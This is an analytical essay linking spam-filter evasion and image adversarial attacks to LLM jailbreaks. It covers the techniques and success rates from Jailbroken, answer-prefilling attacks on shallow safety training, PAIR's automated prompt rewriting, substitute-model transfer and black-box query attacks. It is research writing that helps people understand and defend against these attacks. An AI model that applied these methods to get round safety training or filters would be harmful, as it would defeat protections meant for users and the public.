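Spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters about a decade before the fast gradient sign method. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, saw only two ways past a filter that scores words: add more good words or use fewer bad ones. People who write jailbreaks by hand also work only with words, and some of their tricks look much the same. The spam tricks are easier to explain because the filter's score is a plain sum.

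### How harmless words outweigh suspicious ones

The most popular spam filter of the time was naive Bayes, which treats every word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote its score as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}.$$

The first term depends on the share of mail that is spam. Each later term is one word's weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold.

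Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the threshold is also zero. If "pills" occurs in 4 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail, its weight is the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7. If "agenda" and some other office words each occur in 0.5 per cent of spam and 2 per cent of legitimate mail, each has a weight of about −1.4. A sender who keeps "pills" and adds office words gets these scores:

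| Office words added | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | Blocked |
| 1 | 2.3 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.9 | Blocked |
| 3 | −0.5 | Delivered |

The recipient can still read the offer and skip the office words, but in the sum they count in full.

The sender has to find words with negative weights. Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that Graham had argued spammers couldn't do this, because the best words are the names of a recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which differ from person to person. Graham-Cumming tested the idea in 2004 on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through.

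Graham-Cumming then gave the attacker feedback. Each message contained a remote image that showed the sender whether the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from the results which added words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that got spam through. Turning off remote images stops the attack. He calls the attack "poisoning", but it is evasion in the terms used here, because the attacker gets through by changing the message.

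Lowd and Meek measured how many words an attacker needs to add to spam to get it past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but training sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through.

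Random dictionary words backfired, probably because so many spammers already used them that they had become a sign of spam. Words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and test messages to the filter reduced the number further:

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compare public texts with spam, no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
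| Send test messages, take the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Send test messages, look for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

To search with test messages, the attacker starts from a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so the blocked one is usually just over the threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to that version in turn, and any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight. The same word will help in any other message, because its weight doesn't depend on the words around it.

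The maximum entropy filter let through 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but an attacker using test messages needed far fewer words to defeat it. Its most negative weight was −0.63 on the rescaled measure, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a few well-chosen words could lower a message's spam score substantially.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost to the sender and delivery has a value. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and leaves the message alone if those changes cost more than delivery is worth. In the example above, deleting "pills" alone would close the gap, but the message might no longer sell anything. If that deletion costs the sender 10 and each added word costs 1, adding three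 office words is the better choice. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the sender knows the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic.

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, the attacks with test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87 per cent for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99 per cent for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on data that included the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But Lowd and Meek did not report repeating the search for good words against the retrained filters. They assumed, and said they hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

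### "Jailbroken" and its two causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of hand-written jailbreaks, tracing them to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots.

Competing objectives are a conflict between goals. A developer trains a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals usually agree. A jailbreaker can write a prompt in which a refusal would go against the first two. Attacks of this kind include:

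- asking the model to begin its answer in an agreeable way;
- forbidding the usual phrases of a refusal;
- giving the model a character to play who has no rules;
- demanding a style in which the usual refusals don't fit.

Mismatched generalisation is a gap in coverage. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms for which nobody taught it to refuse. Attacks of this kind include:

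- encoding the request or translating it into another language;
- splitting sensitive words or replacing them with synonyms;
- burying the request among unrelated tasks;
- asking for an unusual output format.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks, and tested them in spring 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacker was a black-box user who could not change the system prompt. The main test had 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, without checking whether it was accurate. These are some of the success rates:

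| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None, the plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal phrases forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| The three attacks above combined | 56% | 66% |
| A longer combination | 94% | 81% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The longer combination also had success rates of 93 per cent on GPT-4 and 87 per cent on Claude for 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. All these figures are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models many times.

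The control tests are more useful today because they help explain why the attacks worked. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a simple greeting, that attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent. When they reversed the rules against refusal phrases in the other attack, its success rate fell from 25 per cent to zero. Both attacks therefore depended on what the added instructions asked for, not just on making the prompt longer or unusual.

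The best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The encoded request succeeded in only 3 per cent of attempts, and 91 per cent of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model could not follow encoded instructions. GPT-4 could follow them, which made it vulnerable to jailbreaks that used them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because each new ability needs its own safety training. They also argued that a filter has to be about as capable as the model it protects, because it can't flag messages that it can't decode.

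Claude's results resemble those of the retrained spam filters. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and the role-play prompt that worked well on GPT-4 failed completely on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless question in the same role play. But each of the 32 requests still got through with some other attack. Three years later, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesized that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because safety training has not covered the combination.

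### Where the spam comparison holds

The instructions added in a jailbreak serve a similar purpose to the office words added to spam. Both leave the objectionable content in place and make the outcome the attacker wants more likely. But a jailbreak depends on the language model carrying out the added instructions, whereas the recipient of spam ignores the office words.

Encoded requests resemble another old spam trick, putting spaces or symbols inside a word such as the name of a drug. The trick works because the filter is separate from the reader, who can still recognize the word when the filter cannot. In a jailbreak without an outside filter, the same model both reads and screens the request. GPT-4 read the encoded request well enough to answer it and still did not refuse. The filter's failure to recognize the word explains the spam trick, but an explanation of jailbreaks has to show how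 a model can understand a request without treating it as one to refuse.

Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence because they had no access to the commercial models' weights or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

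### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is weak because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest almost as it was.

In their simplest experiment, Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests and Gemma to 85.4 per cent. When the researchers started each answer with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. A model that has only learned to predict text will usually finish a refusal that someone else has begun, because refusals in ordinary writing continue that way. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by making the opening of a refusal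 likely and changing little else.

The safety-trained versions of both models fit this account. Qi and colleagues compared their token probabilities with those of the base models over the course of harmful answers, and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. The consequences follow from how a language model assigns a probability to a whole answer. If $h_1$ is the opening of a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

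$$P(h\mid x) = P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training lowers the probability that the model starts a harmful answer from 0.9 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it continues once started at 0.95. The harmful answer now appears about once in a thousand tries, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. An attacker who can supply the opening of the answer bypasses the first probability and succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

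Some commercial services let users write the start of the model's answer, and anyone can do it with an open model. On the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, supplying five tokens of a harmful answer gave a success rate of 42.1 per cent, and supplying 40 tokens raised it to 57.0 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggest that models don't learn to recover from a harmful opening because people who write example answers have no reason to begin with harmful advice and then refuse. They suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because it scores only answers the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening.

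To fill the gap, they then trained the model further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. Afterwards, the attack with five supplied tokens succeeded on 2.8 per cent of attempts, and the one with 40 tokens on 4.5 per cent. The success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on one set of requests and from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on another. The model lost little of its usefulness, winning 49.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model on ordinary tasks, down from 51.8 per cent.

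This result complicates the account in *Jailbroken*, which uses the agreeable opening as an example of competing objectives because pre-training makes a refusal unlikely after it. Qi and colleagues describe the same mechanism, but in their test, training on a few hundred examples of a situation missing from safety training removed most of the weakness. The conflict between objectives may therefore matter less here than a gap in the training data, which would make the attack a case of mismatched generalisation. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and supplying an opening is a stronger attack than asking the model for one.

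Shallow training also doesn't explain why encoded requests work. It explains why a model keeps complying once it has started, but in this attack the user doesn't supply the start of the answer, so the model must begin to comply on its own. Mismatched generalisation is still the better explanation for why it begins.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, citing Qi and colleagues. It proposes training a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. The effects of that training spread over the whole assessment and peak near the decision, so shallowness seems to depend on how developers train a model.

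### Why training leaves harmful answers possible

A statistical argument reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't lose its abilities. Wei and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's training had such a penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the score that an answer receives and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of the training is

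$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential is never zero, so any answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Suppose the earlier model complied with a harmful request nine times as often as it refused. If a refusal scores higher by $10\beta$, the ratio of compliance to refusal falls from 9 to about 0.0004, or one harmful answer in roughly 2,400. If the attacker rewords the request so that the scoring model gives both answers the same score, the ratio stays at 9 and the model complies 90 per cent of the time.

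Both causes from *Jailbroken* appear in this formula. Objectives compete because the penalty preserves the model's earlier helpfulness, which is desirable for ordinary requests but not for harmful ones. Mismatched generalisation occurs where $r$ fails to favour a refusal because the request is unlike those used in training.

The argument only describes an ideal outcome of one kind of training, and a harmful answer with a probability of one in a trillion is possible but of no practical use. It also gives an attacker no way to find a wording that works. The formula explains why safety training of this kind can't offer a guarantee, but measuring the remaining risk takes experiments.

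### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers look for causes in a model's hidden layers, the stages between its input and output. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared how several open models process jailbreak prompts and harmless ones. The models included base versions, versions trained to follow instructions, and one whose safety training had been removed. In all of them, the two kinds of prompt left patterns different enough for a small classifier to tell apart.

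These patterns may largely reflect how jailbreak prompts are written rather than a safeguard failing, because they also appear in base models, which have no safety training to defeat. Kadali and Papalexakis themselves warn that a layer where the prompts differ strongly does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

They then skipped such layers while the model was running. This blocked 78 per cent of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94 per cent of harmless prompts. They used the model without safety training so that existing refusals would not confuse the result. The test therefore shows that the layers matter for producing the harmful answer, but not how a jailbreak gets past a refusal. At most, the results suggest that models hold information that could help identify a jailbreak, even when safety training has not taught them to act on it. That would fit mismatched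 generalisation, but other explanations remain possible.

### Real patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples for image classifiers exploit faint pixel patterns that help predict the correct label but that people don't notice. On this view, the classifier learns these patterns, and an attacker changes them while leaving alone the ones people rely on.

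The closest match in text is the attack on spam filters. The word "agenda" is more common in legitimate mail than in spam, so it is valid evidence for a filter, but no person would decide that an advertisement for pills was legitimate because it contained the word. The filter is vulnerable because it relies on a useful pattern that its owner would not have chosen.

Hand-written jailbreaks don't fit well with the idea that attacks exploit patterns people don't understand. They use role play, rules about wording and appeals for sympathy, which people understand easily. Wei and colleagues name this as one difference between jailbreaks and most adversarial examples. They also stress that a jailbreak draws out an ability the model has, whereas a classical attack causes an error. The gibberish suffixes from gradient searches might fit better, but their strangeness to people doesn't prove that they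 exploit the same kind of pattern.

### Odd inputs and unspecified behaviour

Pfau's *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* divides attacks by what they exploit instead of using the two usual names. "Cognition attacks" exploit how a particular model processes its input. A model has many useful internal mechanisms, and an odd enough input can combine them to produce bad behaviour. Pfau's examples include gradient-made suffixes and encoded requests. "Generalization attacks" exploit something that training left open. For instance, ordinary training examples may not settle what a model should do when a user asks for dangerous instructions and claims that someone will kill them if the model refuses.

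The distinction is meant to help choose a defence. Pfau expects more data and exploration to reduce generalization attacks steadily, but is less sure how much they would reduce cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, but rewording is less likely to stop a plea for help, because the plea keeps its meaning.

Encoded requests are hard to classify. Pfau counts them as cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues use them as their main example of mismatched generalisation. Both descriptions seem reasonable. The input is odd, and decoding it first would fix that. But the attack also works because safety training did not cover encoded text, and training on examples of encoded requests paired with refusals would probably help, at least against the encoding used in those examples.

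Cognition attacks have an obvious classical counterpart in gradient attacks on images, where the developer knows the right answer and the model gets it wrong.

Generalization attacks have only a partial counterpart in classical machine learning. The good-word attack passes Pfau's practical test, since retraining on disguised spam restored the filters, which had not learned from the original data how to classify an advertisement full of office words. But the correct label for such an advertisement was never in doubt. A plea involving a threat to someone's life can be harder, because the developer may not have decided what the model should do, or different people would decide differently. A jailbreaker can build an attack around that disagreement. Lowd and Meek mention that Hotmail users did not always agree on what counted as spam, but the attacker in their study gained nothing from this.

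### Why people do better with text and programs with images

People write many of the strongest jailbreaks, whereas programs generate the strongest attacks on images. Rando and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a formula for harm and to text being discrete. They also point out that many successful jailbreaks use a persona, a long conversation or social pressure, which are hard to express as a quantity for a program to maximise.

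Spam shows that the discreteness of text isn't a sufficient explanation. Lowd and Meek's program had no access to gradients and could see only whether each test message got through, yet it found nine words that would get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. This was possible because the filter adds up fixed weights, so the program could test each word once and reuse the result in every message.

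The effects of a jailbreak's parts don't add up as simply. On Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening worked on none of the 32 requests, the ban on refusal phrases on 5 and the encoding on 12. Together they worked on 21, four more than the total for the three separate attacks. The difference is small, but it suggests that a search which tests each part separately and drops those that fail, as the agreeable opening did, could miss a good combination.

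People can guess which parts might work together because they understand what the words mean. Chatbots learn from human writing, so a person's sense of how a conversation will continue gives them some idea of how the model will respond. They have no such sense of how changing one pixel's value by three steps affects a classifier. A jailbreaker can also try a different idea after a refusal, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient can only keep swapping tokens.

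This advantage depends on programs being unable to understand text, but language models can understand it. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes how insights from hand-written jailbreaks influenced more advanced attacks. Wei and colleagues had already used GPT-4 for part of the work in one of their attacks, having it pick out the sensitive phrases in a request so that the attacker could disguise them. The attack succeeded on 34 per cent of the requests against GPT-4 itself and on 59 per cent against Claude.

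## Attacks without access to the model's weights

People who attack a commercial chatbot usually can't compute gradients, because the company doesn't release the model's weights. The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 34 ways of jailbreaking a language model, only six of which need the target's weights. Researchers who attacked image classifiers had the same problem years earlier and found two solutions. An attacker can train a substitute model and attack that instead, or send the target many queries and use each answer to choose the next query.

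### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave their attacker very little to work with. The attacker could send images to a remote classifier and read the labels that came back, but knew neither the network's design nor its training data. The attack went as follows:

1. Collect a few images of the right general kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
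2. Ask the target to label them, and train a network of one's own, the substitute, on the results.
3. Alter each image in the direction in which the substitute's output for its label changes fastest, and add the altered images to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Make adversarial examples for the substitute with an ordinary white-box method, and send them to the target.

The third step concentrates the queries on the inputs most useful for training the substitute. When the researchers sent random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The set of images doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

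Papernot and colleagues tested this attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without revealing how. They began training one substitute with 150 standard test images and another with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They then used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of its range, which is a large change. The target misclassified 84.24 per cent of the examples made with the first substitute and 78.72 per cent of those made with the second, even though the second labelled only 67 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. An inaccurate substitute is evidently good enough if its boundaries between classes run in roughly the same places as the target's.

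The same approach worked against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, it succeeded 96.19 per cent of the time against Amazon's classifier and 88.94 per cent against Google's, even though the substitute was only a logistic regression, a simple linear model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could each serve as a substitute for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

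### Finding a boundary with ten answers

An attacker who can send enough queries doesn't need a substitute. Take a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and blend them pixel by pixel:

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_{\text{cat}} + t\,x_{\text{dog}}.$$

The classifier outputs "cat" at $t=0$ and "dog" at $t=1$, so the label must change somewhere in between. Suppose it changes at $t=0.3$. The attacker queries the midpoint, $t=0.5$, and gets "dog", so there is a boundary between 0 and 0.5. A query at 0.25 returns "cat", which narrows the interval to between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line. Pixel values differ by at most 255 between the two photographs, so the uncertainty in each pixel's value at the boundary is then at most a quarter of one colour step.

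A picture that is 30 per cent dog is still visibly a blend, so the attacker has to find a place where the classifier's decision boundary is closer to the original cat photograph. This search takes most of the queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) does it with a random walk called the boundary attack, which starts from a picture that the classifier already mislabels. At each stage, the program tries a small sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small step towards the original. It keeps only the changes that leave the label wrong.

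The boundary attack found changes about as small as those from gradient attacks, but it needed far more predictions. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, it used about 1.2 million predictions per image, while one strong white-box attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradients. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models that recognised brands and celebrities, although many of the altered pictures had slight visible noise.

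Later work has tried to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions of change without locating the boundary exactly. It picks one distance and tests whether a change of that size fools the classifier in each direction. If the change works in only one direction, that direction is better.

Two prompts can't be connected by a line of intermediate inputs, because no text is halfway between a request that a chatbot refuses and one that it answers. An attacker could change one into the other word by word, as Lowd and Meek's program did with email. But the intermediate texts may be nonsense, and the chatbot may start answering only because the request is no longer harmful.

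A deeper problem is that the boundary attack needs to start from an input that already produces the wrong output. It then uses its queries to make that input resemble the original. For images, a starting input is easy to find, since random noise or a picture of something else will do. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble anything, so an attacker who had a starting input would already have a working jailbreak.

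Chatbots are also less consistent than classifiers. They usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. A search that halves the range at each step cannot recover from an early mistake, and if each of ten responses had a 90 per cent chance of being reliable, all ten would be reliable only about 35 per cent of the time.

### Weights, scores and text

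Black-box access comes in two forms that differ a great deal in what they allow. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of access to a language model or classifier:

| Access | What the attacker gets | Use against an image classifier | Use against a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The design, the weights, the internal states and any gradient | Projected gradient descent | Greedy Coordinate Gradient |
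| Output scores | A score for every class or possible next token | Estimating the gradient from many small changes | Keeping changes that make an agreeing answer more likely |
| Generated text only | The finished answer, or a label without a score | The boundary attack | Rewording the prompt after each refusal |

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still get a rough estimate of them from the model's scores. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. The attacker can change each number slightly in turn and record how the score changes, which gives a rough gradient using 3,072 extra queries.

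An attacker who sees a chatbot's scores can detect progress that isn't visible in its text. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of an agreeing opening from 0.001 to 0.004. With the scores, the attacker can see this fourfold improvement after one query. Someone who sees only the text would almost certainly get a refusal both times, and would need about a thousand attempts with the first prompt to expect one agreeing answer.

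Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power at every level of access, because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all. The cost of an attack matters more to an attacker who pays for each query.

### A language model that writes the prompts

An attacker with the lowest level of access has to guess which prompts will work. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, which uses a second language model to make these guesses. PAIR gives this attacking model a forbidden goal and general persuasion strategies. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If the attempt fails, the attacking model uses the exchange and the verdict to write a new prompt.

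PAIR ran 30 such exchanges side by side for each request and stopped each after three rounds, so it sent at most 90 queries. The results for 100 harmful requests, on models that are now several generations old, were:

| Target | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 |
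| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

PAIR's average query counts understate the number of queries it needs per success because they exclude failed attempts. Claude Instant's average of 13.7 comes from three successes. If PAIR used all 90 queries on each of the other 97 requests, it made about 2,900 queries per success. The same calculation for Vicuna gives about 22, compared with an average of 10 when failures are excluded.

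Chao and colleagues compare PAIR with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which used roughly 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56 per cent of requests against Vicuna and 2 per cent against Llama-2. PAIR needs far fewer model runs. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, where nobody counts or reads the queries, so the two query counts do not measure the same burden on the attacker.

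The success rates may be too low because the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47 per cent of the answers that human experts counted as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose it after comparing possible judges with the experts on 100 answers, partly because it wrongly reported a jailbreak in only 7 per cent of the harmless cases.

PAIR and the boundary attack both use only the target's final output. The boundary attack gets one bit from each query, indicating whether the label is still wrong, while PAIR's attacking model uses the wording of a refusal and a good deal of prior information about how people persuade one another. This probably explains how PAIR can succeed within dozens of queries even though it has no distance measure to guide its search through possible prompts.

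### How well jailbreaks transfer between chatbots

Chao and colleagues also took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and sent them unchanged to other models. Of the successful suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 57 per cent also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4 per cent worked on each of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. PAIR's prompts worked about as often on GPT-3.5 (52 per cent) and much more often on GPT-4 (27 per cent) and Gemini Pro (25 per cent). Neither kind worked in more than 1 per cent of attempts against Llama-2 or the two versions of Claude.

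Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's advantage to its readable prompts. This is plausible, since language models learn from much the same human writing and may respond to persuasion in similar ways. Llama-2 and Claude also resisted PAIR when it attacked them directly, so the near-zero transfer rates may simply reflect how robust the targets are rather than how much they differ from Vicuna.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on a much larger scale. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the 10,329 prompts from 20 open models. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. The average of a prompt's ten scores measured its strength, and the highest score determined whether it counted as a success. A prompt that produces one fully harmful answer and nine refusals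 is therefore a success with a strength of only 0.1.

Angell and colleagues compared pairs of models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly in its hidden layers, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. In highly similar pairs, a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity helps but isn't necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

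Transfer might also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks written for large models work on small ones often enough to be useful for defence. In its opening example, the same prompt led both a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and OPT-125m, which has 125 million, to produce unsafe text. This is weak evidence of transfer, because OPT-125m was trained only to predict text and has no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome.

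### Substitutes for chatbots

Training a substitute for a large language model once seemed unrealistic. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* said that only a handful of companies had the data and computing power to imitate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Angell and colleagues avoided most of that cost by making an open model more like the target. They trained the open model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in 5,120 of the open model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one of three model pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

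In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the retrained model transferred better to the target. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and the suffixes that the researchers built against the retrained model with Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

Papernot and colleagues chose queries that traced the decision boundary they wanted to cross, but Angell and colleagues never sent the target a harmful request, so they learned nothing directly about which requests it would refuse. A company watching for suspicious questions would have seen only ordinary ones, though sending 52,000 of them might attract attention. All the targets were open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and it is uncertain how well the method would work on a much larger commercial model.

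Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. When they deliberately made models' representations more similar, jailbreaks transferred better between the models, which suggests that similarity causes transfer. But gaps in safety training could still be the underlying cause, because models that represent text similarly may also generalize from their safety training in similar ways and end up with the same gaps.

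### Why image jailbreaks stay with one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found that images optimised to jailbreak one chatbot had little or no effect on others, even though adversarial images sometimes transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between chatbots. Their paper, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. The gradient attack always succeeded against the model it was optimised on. Optimising one image against eight models at once broke all eight but didn't help with a ninth.

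Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one test, four existing models had started from identical parts, but three had received more training data than the first. An image made for the first model raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the first model itself. Images made to attack eight close relatives of a target together transferred strongly to it, except when its training had followed a different sequence of stages. The researchers do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

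*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on where an attack acts. Suppose two networks compute the same function but arrange their internal numbers differently. For some input, the first holds $(a, b)$ and outputs the first number, while the second holds $(b, a)$ and outputs the second number. Both output $a$, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 directly to the first internal number of each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

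In general, let $w$ be the weights that turn a network's internal numbers into its output, and let $\delta$ be the change to those numbers. If the second network's arrangement differs from the first's by a matrix $Q$, then the effects on the two outputs are

$$w\cdot\delta \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

For a random rotation of $H$ internal numbers, the second effect is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the first, or about 1.2 per cent when $H$ is 4,096. The second effect points in the wrong direction half the time.

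In many chatbots that accept pictures, a component called an adapter passes the vision model's output to the language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture therefore acts like a direct change to the language model's internal numbers, and that each chatbot's adapter arranges these numbers differently. Text enters through words that all the models share.

Several experiments fit this account. Gupta and colleagues attacked language models by optimising internal numbers in place of words, and the attacks hardly ever worked on independently developed models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in later training. Text suffixes made against two chatbots that accept images transferred to others, with success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Attacks that directly optimised the adapter's output also transferred.

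Gupta and colleagues' argument is weakest for images. Pixels are a shared input just as words are, and attacks on pixels transfer between ordinary classifiers. The argument has to treat an image as if it were already part of the chatbot's internal representations, which seems reasonable for models with adapters but may not apply to those that process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the unreliability of their attacks on internal representations.

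If the account is right, it also explains a trade-off for attackers. Gradient attacks that use images succeed easily, but the internal states they produce have little meaning in another model. Text attacks are harder to find but more likely to work on other models.

### Deployed chatbots as targets

The target usually stays the same in laboratory tests. MetaMind's classifier didn't change between queries, and anyone can download Vicuna and repeat an experiment on it. A company's public chatbot is a less predictable target.

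A company's chatbot may have undisclosed filters, so a user who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. This makes it harder to choose the next attempt, because rewording that helps against one may not help against the other. Filters also complicate transfer attacks, which are developed on a substitute that imitates the model. Such an attack may work on the real model and still fail because a filter blocks the answer.

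The company can also change the model or its filters without telling anyone. A prompt may then stop working, and a researcher trying to repeat an earlier result can't be sure of testing the same system. Dated model versions, which Chao and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, help only while the company keeps them available. Spammers already faced filters that changed and blocked messages without explanation, so neither difficulty is entirely new.

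Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries a security system flags as bad are riskier for an attacker than others, because they can lead to usage limits or a suspended account. Earlier studies had counted all queries equally. The boundary attack looks much worse when flagged queries are given more weight, since it deliberately keeps crossing to the side of the decision boundary that a filter would flag.

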